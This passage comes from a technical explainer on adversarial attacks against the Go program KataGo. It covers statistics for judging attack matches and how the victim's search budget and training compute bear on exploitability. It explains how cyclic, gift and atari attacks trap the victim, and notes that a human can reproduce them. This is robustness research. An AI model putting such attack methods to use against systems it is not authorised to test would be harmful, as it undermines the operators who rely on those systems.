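where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated games to 1 for games that always end the same way. Suppose an adversary plays 1,000 games, 50 from each of 20 openings, and ρ is 0.3. The effective sample size is 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64. Playing more games from the same openings would hardly help, because the match can never be worth more than about 67 independent games. Adding new openings would help much more.

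The same concern applies to ELF OpenGo's 20 wins, which came against only four players. They are weaker evidence about top professionals in general than wins against 20 different players would be.

Games can look alike and still have independent results. Continuous-adversary, one of the adversaries Tseng's team trained, builds nearly the same shape inside the victim's ring every time. If each game starts from an empty board and both players make fresh random choices, the results are still independent, and the interval correctly describes the win rate under those settings. But the result may depend on one narrow line of play, and a small change to the victim might reverse it.

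Reused random numbers are a more serious problem, because two machines that start with the same random seed may play identical games, and counting both would add no information. An experimenter can look for copies by comparing the move records, including rotated and reflected versions of the board. Tseng and colleagues turned the boards so that each adversary's rings lined up, then made heat maps of where the rings appear. The maps show much less variety for continuous-adversary than for base-adversary.

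The formulas also assume the win rate is the same throughout the match. A computer with the wrong settings would break this assumption. Fishtest uses a *chi-squared test*, which compares actual counts with expected ones, to find computers whose results differ too much from the rest.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Sequential tests account for repeated checking by setting their stopping limits in advance. If an experimenter instead keeps checking an ordinary p-value and stops when it falls below 5%, the chance of a false positive rises above 5%.

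Suppose two victims are equally exploitable, and the experimenter compares them after each of ten equal batches of games. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across all ten is about 19%. Requiring a p-value below about 1% at every check would bring the overall risk back to 5%.

Extending a match because its result is disappointing causes the same problem. If the experimenter plays 50 games, finds no significant difference and adds 50 more, the final p-value should account for both checks. Adding games is fine if the plan allowed for it from the start.

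When many games run at once, the short ones finish first, so a sequential test should process the games in the order they started.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Training an adversary produces many checkpoints. An experimenter who reports the one with the highest score in a short match is probably reporting a lucky result.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 80%, and each plays 50 games. The highest-scoring one will win about 45 games on average, or 90%. Reporting that figure overstates the win rate by 10 percentage points and the lower bound on exploitability by 0.10.

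Choosing the best checkpoint is legitimate, since any adversary's true win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. But it is a mistake to use the same games both to choose the checkpoint and to estimate its win rate. After choosing, the experimenter should play fresh games and calculate the win rate from those alone.

Wang and colleagues used 50 games per checkpoint to plot base-adversary's progress and 1,052 games to evaluate the strongest checkpoint, which won 1,007 of them. With that many games, any bias from choosing the strongest checkpoint is negligible. Even if the 1,052 included 50 games that had helped to select it, and it had won all 50, its win rate in the other 1,002 would be 95.5%, compared with 95.7% overall.

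When playing fresh games is impractical, the experimenter can correct for the number of checkpoints instead. With 20 checkpoints, this means allowing each one a 0.25% risk of error instead of 5%. For a best score of 45 out of 50, the lower limit on the win rate is then about 73%, which is valid but well below the observed 90%.

Researchers can also avoid choosing checkpoints by their scores if they fix a rule in advance. In their rounds of hardening, Tseng's team always took the latest checkpoint of each adversary. They chose victims by hand, mainly by win rate, but favoured checkpoints whose neighbours had also done well. This makes a single lucky score less likely to determine the choice, but it doesn't completely remove the bias, which makes the chosen victim look safer than it is.

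Luck can also create false patterns in a graph. In one experiment, Wang's team varied how many of the victim's visits the adversary simulated and played 48 games at each setting. The win rate generally rose, and the team attributed the exceptions to the small samples. At a win rate near 50%, 48 games have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so small dips and peaks are weak evidence of a real change.

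### What to report

Counts are the most useful figures to report because readers can calculate any interval from "7 wins in 40 games", whereas "17.5%" could also come from 2,000 games. Counts also help readers notice inconsistencies. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the main text gives base-adversary's win rate at ten million visits as 72% over 50 games, but an appendix gives 76.7%. No whole number of wins in 50 games gives 76.7%, so the appendix presumably describes a different set of games. Both figures fall well within the interval of 58% to 84% for the 50 games.

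Besides the players and match settings, a report should therefore state:

- the number of wins, losses and unfinished games, separately for each colour;
- the confidence interval, and the method used to calculate it;
- how many games the experimenter planned, and the rule for stopping;
- how many different openings and random seeds the match used, and how many games were copies;
- for paired games, how often each combination of results occurred;
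- how many checkpoints the experimenter tried, and whether the reported games came after the choice.

For paired games, the combinations matter because readers can't recover them from the totals. In the example with 200 openings, the adversary would also have 110 wins against A and 94 against B if it beat only A from 60 openings and only B from 44. McNemar's test would then give a p-value of about 0.14 instead of 0.02.

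## Does more search make the victim harder to exploit?

In the KataGo matches, an adversary wins less often as the victim's search budget grows, but the size of the drop depends on the attack. Some attacks almost stop working when the victim searches eight times as much, but base-adversary still wins most of its games when base-victim uses ten million visits per move.

### From no search to ten million visits

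Wang and colleagues tested base-adversary over the widest range of search budgets. In the four matches below, the adversary used 600 visits per move, and base-victim played without the pass-alive patch.

| Base-victim's visits per move | Base-adversary's wins | Victim's search threads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 1 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) | 1 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) | 10 |
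| 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) | 1,024 |

When the victim's search budget grows about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to ten million, the adversary's win rate falls by 25 percentage points to 72%. Chance can't plausibly explain the initial fall to 82%, but it could explain the further fall to 72%.

Cruder attacks fail at much lower search budgets. The pass-adversary cannot exploit a victim with 32 visits or more, and the scripted attacks stop working well at 4 visits. A victim can therefore resist some attacks even with too little search to play at a superhuman level.

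Search also made another Go program, a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero, harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues cite an attack by Timbers's team that won 90% of games when the program didn't search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

Later adversaries faced KataGo networks that had already trained on cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues trained *continuous-adversary* against networks leading up to December 2023, and *big-adversary*, named after its large, oblong rings, against the May 2024 network. Three more adversaries attack the network that the team hardened through nine rounds of training. The adversary *a9* is the attacker from the ninth round, while *atari-adversary* and *stall-adversary* trained only against the finished network.

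| Adversary | Victim | Win rate, smaller budget | Win rate, larger budget | Elo lost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-adversary | Base-victim | 97.3% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 41 |
| Retrained base-adversary | May 2023 network | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 54 |
| Continuous-adversary | December 2023 network | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| Big-adversary | May 2024 network | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
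| a9 | Hardened network | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Atari-adversary | Hardened network | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
| Stall-adversary | Hardened network | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 |

Neither study reports the last column, which is calculated from the published win rates. It gives each decline in Elo because percentages are hard to compare near 0% and 100%. In percentage points, base-adversary's drop from 97.3% to 82% is about 1.5 times as large as its drop from 82% to 72%, but in Elo it is more than three times as large (359 points against 99).

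Dividing the change in Elo difference by the number of times the search budget doubles makes different budget ranges comparable. Big-adversary's 75% win rate at 4,096 visits puts it 191 Elo points above its victim, and its 56% win rate at 65,536 visits puts it 42 points above. The budget doubles four times between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, so the adversary's lead shrinks by (191 − 42) / 4, or about 37 points, per doubling.

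Some of these rates are rough. Base-adversary played 50 games at ten million visits, which puts its rate between about 30 and 50 points per doubling. The retrained adversary played only 40 games at 100,000 visits, so its range is wider, at about 20 to 90. Even so, the adversaries fall into two clear groups, with five losing 30 to 70 points per doubling and two losing about 270 to 300.

### Comparing the decline with ordinary play

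More search makes KataGo stronger against any opponent, so an adversary's win rate should fall somewhat. Tseng and colleagues ask whether search helps as much against an adversary as it does in ordinary play. They define a program's *inference-compute robustness* against an adversary as the rate at which the program's win rate rises as it uses more computation per move. (Inference means running a trained network.) Their overall measure is the slowest rate among all the adversaries that the threat model allows.

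The baseline is a match between the victim and a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. The victim's win rate is 50% when the two budgets are equal and rises as the victim's budget grows. The copy is one possible opponent, so the slowest rise over all opponents can't be faster than the rise against the copy. If the victim's win rate rises much more slowly against an adversary than against the copy, the victim lacks inference-compute robustness.

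Ordinary play gives a rough figure for this baseline. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains about 834 Elo points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or about 150 points per doubling. The gain varies with the budget. They also estimate that base-victim gains about 240 points per doubling between 8 and 512 visits. ViT-victim, the transformer program, gains about 110 points between 32,768 and 65,536 visits, according to Tseng and colleagues. All these gains are well above the 30 to 70 points that the stronger adversaries lose when the victim's budget doubles.

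If each doubling of visits adds 150 Elo points, a victim with 65,536 visits would be about 600 points stronger than a copy with 4,096, and the copy would win about 3% of games. That gain would have cut big-adversary's win rate from 75% to about 9%, but the rate fell only to 56%. By the same calculation, base-adversary would have won about 0.25% of games against a victim with ten million visits, but it won 72%.

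Tseng and colleagues reach the same conclusion by plotting the adversaries' win rates beside those of the fixed-budget copies. The strongest adversaries consistently win more often than the copies, so the victim needs more computation to beat them than to beat a copy of itself. By this measure none of the defended programs is robust, although they do fairly well against atari-adversary and gift-adversary.

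The choice of adversary can therefore reverse the conclusion about a program. Someone who tested the hardened network only against atari-adversary and stall-adversary would conclude that 4,096 visits almost eliminate the danger. Against a9, the same network loses 59% of its games at that budget and 42% with sixteen times as much search. The overall measure uses the slowest rate, which is a9's 30 points per doubling, compared with 268 and 304 for the other two.

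### The gift attack, and why it fades

Gift-adversary won 91% of its games when the December 2023 network had 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply when the victim had more than 1,024. Its attack relies on a two-stone gift rather than a ring. After KataGo gives the stones away, the rule against repetition stops it from recapturing, and the adversary uses the delay to secure the key point that revives a dead group (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, *Beyond the Board*, 2024).

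The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under rules against repetition, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. Tseng and colleagues say the gift wouldn't help KataGo even if repetition were legal.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on both research teams, tried to carry out the attack by hand. He beat the December 2023 network when it played without search. He could easily make it blunder, and the main difficulty was keeping the game close enough for the blunder to matter. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

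Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack depends on two conflicting conditions. KataGo must rate the gift highly enough to play it, but its search must not reach the disaster a few moves later. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will probably play one of those instead. If there are none, its search will predict that the adversary continues in the same area and will follow that line to the disaster.

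The adversary therefore has to balance how attractive moves look across the whole board, and the balance has to be more exact as the victim searches more. The program can apparently do this more precisely than a person can. But in the games seen so far, the dead group revives a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so the adversary can't hide the danger by delaying the revival.

The cyclic attack has no such limit. The victim's decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, and the adversary only has to control the area around the ring. The attack also works better when the victim spends few of its search visits on that area, so the adversary doesn't need to draw the search there.

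Atari-adversary does build a ring, but its trap closes quickly. It leaves many of its stones in *atari*, where the victim could capture them on its next move. It also gets the victim to include *bamboo joints* in the ring. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them. It normally keeps the pairs connected because if the opponent takes one point in the gap, the player can take the other. The adversary then threatens to split a joint. The victim defends it instead of capturing one of the exposed stones, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

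In a LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one commenter suggested that the gift and atari attacks might exploit the search horizon. The collapse would be a few moves too far ahead for the network to detect, and the search would visit the dangerous line too few times to find it. KataGo's developer replied that the atari attack still targets a cyclic group. Both can be right, because the cyclic group may cause the network's error while the distance to the capture determines how much search is needed to correct it.

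### What else changes with the search budget?

A lower win rate for the adversary at a larger search budget doesn't prove that the victim detects the trap better, because several other things change at the same time, according to Wang and colleagues.

As the victim searches more, the adversary predicts its moves less accurately, because A-MCTS-S ignores the victim's search. The team compared prediction methods using an older version of base-adversary with 200 visits per move. It won all its games when it simulated the victim's full search, but won less often when it ignored that search. Part of the apparent protection from more search therefore came from the adversary's poor model of the victim.

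Prediction errors also affect the match at a million visits. Base-adversary lost five games from a winning position, and in all five, simulating 100,000 of the victim's visits was enough to find the right move. If it had won those games, its win rate would have fallen by 5 to 8 percentage points between 4,096 and a million visits, instead of 15. The exact figure depends on how many losses better predictions would have prevented at 4,096 visits.

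Pelrine himself beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits. He later beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt at imitating big-adversary, and ViT-victim at 65,536 visits. These individual wins don't establish a win rate, but they show that a person can beat a large search with this attack, without access to the victim's network.

A larger budget can also take the victim outside the range the adversary trained against. Base-adversary's training stopped at 131,072 visits, so a victim using ten million visits searches 76 times as much as any it had faced. Tseng and colleagues trained most of their adversaries against victims using about 1,000 visits or fewer. Continuous-adversary, big-adversary and a9 still remained dangerous at 65,536 visits, but gift-adversary, atari-adversary and stall-adversary did not.

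Longer training or a better starting point may explain the difference, as Tseng and colleagues suggest. But stall-adversary, like continuous-adversary and a9, descends from an attacker that could already beat a strong victim with a large search.

The victim may also form fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who seldom eats poisonous mushrooms because they dislike mushrooms, but who is no better at recognizing the poisonous ones. A victim that avoids rings by accident would lose fewer games to this adversary, but another adversary might be able to force a ring.

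Tseng and colleagues mapped where base-adversary's rings appear when the victim has 16 visits and when it has 4,096, and found little difference. But the maps include only games that the adversary won by capturing a ring, so they can't show how often the victim avoided forming one.

Extra search threads weaken the victim, which makes search look less helpful than it is. The benchmark loss is about 2 Elo points per thread. At that rate, the 1,024 threads used at ten million visits would lower the victim's rating by about 2,000 points, several times what ten times as much search normally adds. The rate is unlikely to hold for that many threads, so the size of the actual loss is unknown.

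### Testing search on fixed positions

To remove most of these complications, Wang and colleagues also tested the victim on single positions. They took ten games that the patched base-victim had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each, Pelrine found the last position from which the victim could still have won. The team then had KataGo search each position again with larger budgets and checked whether it ranked a winning move first.

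The ring already exists in such a position, so the victim can't benefit from avoiding it. The adversary makes no moves, so its predictions and training don't affect the result either. Pelrine chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, because many others allow moves that only delay the outcome.

The team ran a similar test on six positions in which only three moves separated the decisive mistake from the capture, to see whether a large search could still miss such short traps.

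| Visits | Solved, of the ten positions | Solved, of the six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search made KataGo better at evaluating rings, but solving eight of the ten positions took over 300 times the original budget, and progress wasn't always steady. In one position, KataGo chose a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000. At 500,000 visits, it still chose a losing move in one of the two unsolved positions and an inconclusive move in the other.

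A trap's difficulty didn't depend only on how far away the capture was. In the one short trap still unsolved at 500,000 visits, KataGo also failed at a million and found the right move only at 2.5 million. This is probably because the search spends few visits on moves the network gives a low probability, so it can overlook even a short sequence.

ViT-victim needed much less search to correct its mistake in the 11×11 position that Tseng and colleagues built by hand. Black is winning in that position, and they report that ViT-victim's estimate of White's chances fell from 79.9% with 512 visits to 6.5% with 2,048. But the position did not come from training against large searches. On the full board, an adversary trained against ViT-victim won 78% of its games when ViT-victim had 65,536 visits.

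The ten positions came from games played by an older version of base-adversary, which had trained against victims using at most 256 visits. The finished version produces harder positions. Wang and colleagues took five random games in which it had beaten a victim using a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits at the last position in each game from which the victim could have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The victim had lost these games heavily, by 97.5 to 189.5 points, according to the game records in *Game analysis*.

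Longer traps may explain part of the difference. Moves-to-capture averaged 6.36 in the older adversary's wins and 8.36 in the finished adversary's wins against a victim using ten million visits. Six of the older adversary's traps were only three moves long, while all of the finished adversary's were at least five.

Selection could account for a substantial part of that two-move gap. A victim with ten million visits probably escapes the more obvious traps, which leaves the longer ones among the adversary's wins. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect can't be large, because the adversary still wins about three quarters of its games. But if trap lengths followed a bell curve and the victim escaped exactly the shortest quarter of the traps, the average length of those remaining would rise by about one and a half moves. The true effect is probably smaller, because real escapes won't depend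 on length alone.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, saw a similar pattern when the program began training on cyclic positions. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he wrote that the latest network had improved mostly in positions close to the capture. He expected that an attacker would succeed by making the capture inevitable much earlier, and that the network would need several more generations to extend what it had learned about the final positions to earlier ones.

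### How much search would be enough?

At 41 Elo points per doubling, base-adversary's win rate would fall to 50% when base-victim had about 160 million visits per move, and to 5% at about a trillion. If ten million visits take an hour, those searches would take about 16 hours and 11 years per move, respectively. These visit counts are extrapolated from four matches, two of them small, and the trend may not continue.

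The positions searched for a billion visits give reason to doubt that this trend continues. If it did, base-adversary would win about 35% of its games at that budget, compared with 82% at a million, so the victim would have to win more than half of the games it lost at a million visits. Yet KataGo failed to save any of the five lost games that the team tested at a billion visits. Five games is a small sample, though, and a victim with a billion visits might have avoided the trap earlier in the game. In that case, the victim's match results would improve even though KataGo still couldn't see the danger at the last moment.

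Base-adversary still wins 72% of its games when the victim uses ten million visits, though much smaller budgets are normal in practice. That is more than a hundred times the 80,000 visits ELF OpenGo used when it beat top professionals. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust but can't make it fully robust on its own. Combining search with training on cyclic positions helps more, but big-adversary still wins 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

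In a 2026 study of another game, *Legends of Code and Magic*, Rubin also attributes the 28-point gap between the two programs to the search used by the more resistant one, but made only one attack run against each. Testing the same program at several search budgets would better isolate the effect of search.

The newest KataGo network in the matches above dates from May 2024. The KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack them because running them would have required more engineering on their modified version of the program. The win rates therefore apply only to particular networks from 2022 to 2024. Measuring how exploitable a current network is requires an adversary trained against that network and matches at several search budgets.

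## How much does the adversary's own budget matter, and how should compute be counted?

In most of the KataGo matches, the adversary had 600 visits per move, however many the victim had. Against a victim with ten million visits, it doesn't win by searching more. But several attacks work mainly against victims with 512 visits, and those adversaries might be winning because they search more than their opponents. An experimenter can test this by varying the adversary's budget and working out how much compute each side uses per visit. Training compute should be counted too, because anyone with enough computing power can beat a program by training a better one.

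### Varying the adversary's visits

Wang and colleagues gave the patched base-victim 4,096 visits per move and varied base-adversary's budget, with about 150 games at each setting. Base-adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. More visits didn't help and may have hurt.

Errors in predicting the victim may be part of the reason. The adversary's usual search, A-MCTS-S, predicts the victim's replies as if the victim did not search. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, a line of play with five replies has a 59% chance of being right throughout, and one with ten replies has a 35% chance. Searching deeper helps little if the game is unlikely to follow the predicted line.

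Tseng and colleagues ran a similar test on gift-adversary, atari-adversary and stall-adversary, the three that win less often when the victim searches more. With 600 visits against a victim with 512, they had won 81% to 91% of their games. With only 64 visits, an eighth of the victim's, they still won 55% to 91%, and stall-adversary did as well as it had with 600. Without any search, they won 13% to 29%.

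Those last figures are high for a player that doesn't search. Wang and colleagues estimate that 512 visits make base-victim about 1,762 Elo points stronger than it is without search. At that gap, base-victim without search would beat the version with search about once in 25,000 games. The comparison is rough because the three adversaries faced other KataGo networks, but much of their success clearly comes from what their own networks learned in training.

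Search still makes a large difference to these adversaries. Without it, all three would have lost most of their games, and an experimenter who tested them only that way would have missed the weakness.

In the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*, by contrast, Rubin's challenger does appear to owe its edge to searching more than its opponent. It won 51.35% of 10,000 games against the champion, which doesn't search. The same network without search won 26.8%, so search added 24.6 percentage points.

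### What does a visit cost?

Visit counts are a poor way to compare the two players' compute because their networks differ in size. One evaluation of base-victim's network takes about 3.34 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations, according to Wang and colleagues, and one evaluation of the adversary's takes about 7.0 × 10⁸. But the adversary's search also runs the victim's network to predict replies, which Tseng and colleagues estimate happens on about half of the adversary's visits.

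For 600 visits, the total is therefore

300 × (3.34 × 10¹⁰) + 300 × (7.0 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.02 × 10¹³ operations

Dividing by 3.34 × 10¹⁰ gives about 306, so the adversary's 600 visits use as much compute as 306 of the victim's. Nearly all of this compute goes to running the victim's network, and about 2% goes to the adversary's own.

| Victim's visits per move | Adversary's visits, relative to the victim's | Adversary's computation, relative to the victim's |
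|---|---|---|
| 512 | 117% | 60% |
| 4,096 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 10 million | 0.006% | 0.003% |

At 512 visits, the adversary searches more than its opponent by visit count but does only 60% as much computation. With 64 visits, it does about 6% as much.

The adversary does more computation than base-victim whenever the victim has fewer than about 306 visits. Against a victim that doesn't search, it does about 306 times as much. This applies to the pass-adversary's 99.9% win rate and to base-adversary's perfect scores against victims without search. These results are still lower bounds on exploitability, since the definition doesn't limit the challenger's computation. But they are weaker evidence of a specific flaw, because a stronger player could also win by searching more. Novices beat both adversaries, which is better evidence of such a flaw.

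The conversion also depends on the victim. The first opponent in base-adversary's training had a network the same size as base-adversary's, so 600 adversary visits took as much compute as 600 of that opponent's. Against a victim with KataGo's 10-block network, they would take as much compute as about 400 victim visits. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks need about as much compute per visit as base-victim's, so the figure of 306 roughly holds for them too.

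Some systems are too different for a conversion like this. *TsuGO* (2026) uses Go puzzles to compare language models with search programs. It reports budgets in visits for KataGo, simulated playouts for another search program, and tokens (the pieces of text they produce) for the language models. Keeping the original units avoids a misleading conversion, but readers can't tell from them which system used less computation.

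### Is a better prediction worth its cost?

An adversary can use extra computation to make more visits or to predict the victim more accurately. The table compares how much computation four ways of predicting the victim require when the adversary has 600 visits, about 300 of which need a prediction.

| Method | How it predicts the victim's move | Approximate cost per move, in victim-network evaluations |
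|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Policy output | 300 |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Policy output, averaged over rotated and reflected boards | Up to 2,400 |
| A-MCTS-R | A new search with k visits | 300 × k |
| A-MCTS-VM | A copy of the victim's network, trained to predict its moves | 300, plus the cost of training the copy |

Wang and colleagues report that averaging over rotations and reflections didn't improve base-adversary's results against a victim searching with 4,096 visits. The averaging makes predictions of a victim more accurate when the victim doesn't search.

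Simulating the victim's search can help a great deal. It raised the pass-adversary's win rate against a victim using 8 visits from 15.3% to 87.8%, while giving A-MCTS-S more visits instead didn't help. But the simulation took much more compute, because about 100 of the adversary's 200 visits each needed an 8-visit search. The adversary therefore ran the victim's network about 800 times per move, 100 times as often as the victim did.

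Against a victim using 16 visits, the pass-adversary won only 8% of games even with A-MCTS-R, so poor prediction of the victim's moves can't explain most of its losses. A-MCTS-R's recursive search is therefore useful for diagnosing why an attack fails, as well as for attacking. If it restores the adversary's win rate, the victim seemed safe largely because it was hard to predict; otherwise, the victim's extra search probably stops the attack itself.

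For the cyclic attack, the benefit of A-MCTS-R over A-MCTS-S depends on the victim's budget. Up to 128 victim visits, the finished base-adversary already did so well with A-MCTS-S that A-MCTS-R couldn't improve on it. Against a victim with a million visits, there was more room for improvement. For the five games that base-adversary lost from a winning position, the table compares the results of the simulations by Wang and colleagues with the compute they used.

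| Victim visits simulated | Right move found, of five positions | Approximate cost, relative to the victim's million visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A-MCTS-S) | 0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 300% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3,000% |

These compute figures assume that half of the adversary's 600 visits need a simulation. Wang and colleagues count all 600, which doubles the figures. They estimate that simulating 100 visits takes about 60,000 visits per move, or 6% of the victim's budget. Under either count, the adversary could have fixed three of the five mistakes with far less computation than the victim used. If it had then won those three games, its record would have improved from 41 wins in 50 to 44, or 88%. Fixing the other two mistakes would have taken more computation than the victim used.

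The team recommend simulating a small part of the victim's search in future attacks on programs that search heavily, and suggest this could help in training too. They also propose A-MCTS-VM, which would learn to predict the moves the victim chooses after searching. This would use little compute per move, but starting the predictor as a copy of the victim's network requires access to the victim's weights. An attacker could train a predictor from random weights instead, although it would probably need a very large number of games.

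Knowing the opponent may also have helped Rubin's challenger. It won 60.4% of 500 games when it knew the champion's deck, compared with 51.35% when it had to guess. But it used different networks in the two matches, so knowing the deck may not account for the whole gap.

An accurate model of the opponent can even reduce the compute that search needs. In a game with hidden information, a search usually has to start from every situation consistent with what both players can see. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* shows that if the opponent's strategy is fixed and known, the attacker only has to consider the situations consistent with its own information, including its private cards.

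### Caching, threads and time

Counting one network evaluation per visit overstates the compute a search uses. KataGo stores its evaluations and reuses them when the same position comes up again, either on a later turn or through a different order of moves. David Wu told Wang and colleagues that this typically saves 20% to 50% of the compute. The adversary's search also reuses evaluations, and visits to finished games need no evaluation.

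If caching saved the same share of computation for both players, the comparison between them wouldn't change. But if it saved 20% for one player and 50% for the other, the adversary's computation against a 512-visit victim could be from 37% to 96% of the victim's, instead of 60%. Against a 4,096-visit victim, the range would be 5% to 12%. Caching could therefore make the two players' computation nearly equal at 512 visits, but the adversary would still use far less than the victim at 4,096. Logging the number of network evaluations during a match would show the actual ratio.

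Extra search threads affect the time a move takes much more than the amount of computation. They weaken a search with a fixed number of visits, but they can strengthen one with a time limit, because the program can fit in more visits. An experimenter therefore has to choose between giving both sides equal time and giving them equal computation, and has to report the number of threads in either case.

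Time also depends on software. Tseng and colleagues ran their transformer program through a general-purpose system because KataGo's specialized code didn't support it. When they ran two ordinary KataGo networks through the same system, one was 43% slower than usual and the other 28% slower. The networks and the amount of search hadn't changed, so equal time limits would have penalized those networks for their software.

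Using fewer visits doesn't always save time, either. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an attempt to speed up training by stopping some searches early. This reduced the amount of search but hardly shortened the training run, because the games and network updates ran at the same time and most of the search it removed wasn't delaying the run.

### Training-compute robustness

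An adversary's compute per move doesn't include the compute used to train it. Base-adversary needs little compute during a game, but training it took more than 2,000 V100 GPU-days (one V100 GPU-day is a day of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip).

Tseng and colleagues define a program's *training-compute robustness* as the least training computation that produces an adversary able to beat it. The adversary may use no more computation per move than the program does. The definition also needs a target win rate. At level p, the adversary must win at least a share 1 − p of its games:

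robustness at level p = the smallest training cost of any adversary that wins at least 1 − p of its games within the limit per move

Level 0.5 requires a 50% win rate, and level 0.1 requires 90%. A higher figure is better for the program because it means an attack takes more compute.

Each successful attack gives only an upper bound on the compute needed to exploit the program, because nobody can test every way of training an adversary and another method may need less. Similarly, an attack gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. A better attack can only make the program look worse on either measure.

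Reaching a win rate of 0.5 takes at most as much compute as training the program itself, because an attacker who repeats the whole training process gets an equally good player, which should win half its games against the original. An attacker with access to the weights can simply copy the program and needs no training compute.

Dividing a program's robustness by its own training compute gives its *relative* robustness, which at level 0.5 is never more than 100%. A successful attack is informative only if it took well below 100% of the program's training compute. For example, the hardened KataGo network took 28,296 GPU-days to train, including the adversaries it trained against. Base-victim took 77% as much compute and won 66% of its games against the hardened network when both had 4,096 visits. Base-victim is an ordinary Go player that never trained to attack anything, so its success with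 77% of the compute doesn't indicate a special weakness in the hardened network.

The adversaries take much less compute than that. After about 750 GPU-days, base-adversary was already winning most of its games against the patched base-victim at 4,096 visits. The patched program's relative robustness at level 0.5 is therefore at most 3.5%, using the later estimate of base-victim's training compute.

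### How much did base-victim cost to train?

Wang and colleagues estimated that base-victim took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated 21,681. Neither team had a direct record of the total because KataGo's later training ran on many volunteers' computers, so both extrapolated from an earlier stage whose compute was known.

The earlier stage took 6,730 GPU-days and produced about 1.23 billion rows of training data. Base-victim trained on 2.90 billion rows in all. The first estimate assumes that every row cost the same:

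6,730 × 2.90 / 1.23 ≈ 15,881 GPU-days (using the unrounded row counts)

Wang and colleagues present this as a lower bound because the later rows came from larger networks and longer searches. They note that heavier caching in the later stage could undermine the bound.

The second estimate accounts for both differences. It calculates the compute per row from only the last 118.5 days of the earlier stage, when the networks were already large. Producing 761 million rows in that period took 5,451 GPU-days, or about 7.2 GPU-days per million. Longer searches add an estimated 25% to the compute for each later row, which raises the rate to about 9.0 GPU-days per million. The remaining 1.67 billion rows therefore took about 14,950 GPU-days, and adding the original 6,730 gives 21,681.

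The revision changes base-adversary's relative cost, although its own training cost is the same.

| Base-adversary's training, GPU-days | Wins against patched base-victim, 4,096 visits | Relative cost, first estimate | Relative cost, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 64.6% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| 1,206 | 94% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| 2,223 | 95.7% | 14% | 10% |

The attack appears to need less compute under the second estimate, but the difference is small compared with the gap between either estimate and the trivial bound of 100%. Readers who compare relative compute between the two studies should still check which estimate each figure is based on.

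### What belongs in the adversary's bill?

Most of the compute used to train an adversary goes to playing games, and the victim's moves can account for most of that. At the end of base-adversary's training, the victim searched 131,072 visits per move and the adversary searched the equivalent of 306, so more than 99% of the search compute in those games went to the victim's moves. Training against a program that searches heavily therefore takes a lot of compute, even if its weakness is easy to exploit. An attacker can avoid much of this by training against a victim that searches less, if the attack still works when the victim searches more.

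When an adversary is trained from an existing one, the compute count also depends on whether it includes the earlier training. Tseng and colleagues trained big-adversary for only 293 GPU-days, but they started from an adversary that had already taken 3,378. They report the total of 3,671 GPU-days, which is 9% of the compute used to train its victim. The extra training alone is less than 1%. The total is the relevant figure for an attacker who starts with nothing, while one who can download the earlier adversary needs only the extra training.

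An adversary's total training compute can exceed its victim's. ViT-victim, the transformer program, took 563 GPU-days to train. The adversary that beat it in 78% of games took 2,632, or 467% as much, counting the adversary it started from. The extra training specific to ViT-victim accounted for 409 of those GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's training compute. A copy of ViT-victim would take less compute to train than the adversary, but it would win only half its games.

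Some of these figures are lower than the compute actually used, because Tseng and colleagues adjusted their estimates when poor settings had slowed a run. They report 563 GPU-days for training ViT-victim, but the run used 1,247 because the team ran the network at unnecessarily high numerical precision. They report 238 GPU-days for the first adversary in their rounds of hardening, but it used 703 because they had run too few games at once. The adjusted figures are better for predicting how much compute a repeat would need, while the actual figures show how much the experiment used.

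Converting between chips adds more uncertainty. Both teams compared chips by how quickly they generated training games, so the conversion rates partly reflect the software. On a setup that Tseng's team hadn't tuned, a day on an H100 produced only 37% as much data as a day on the older A6000. That rate is suitable for converting the team's compute totals, but not for judging what an H100 can do.

### Matching the budget to the question

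To measure how much a program can lose, the experimenter can give the adversary any amount of search. The experimenter should try several budgets, then play new games with the best one. The victim should have the budget it uses in practice.

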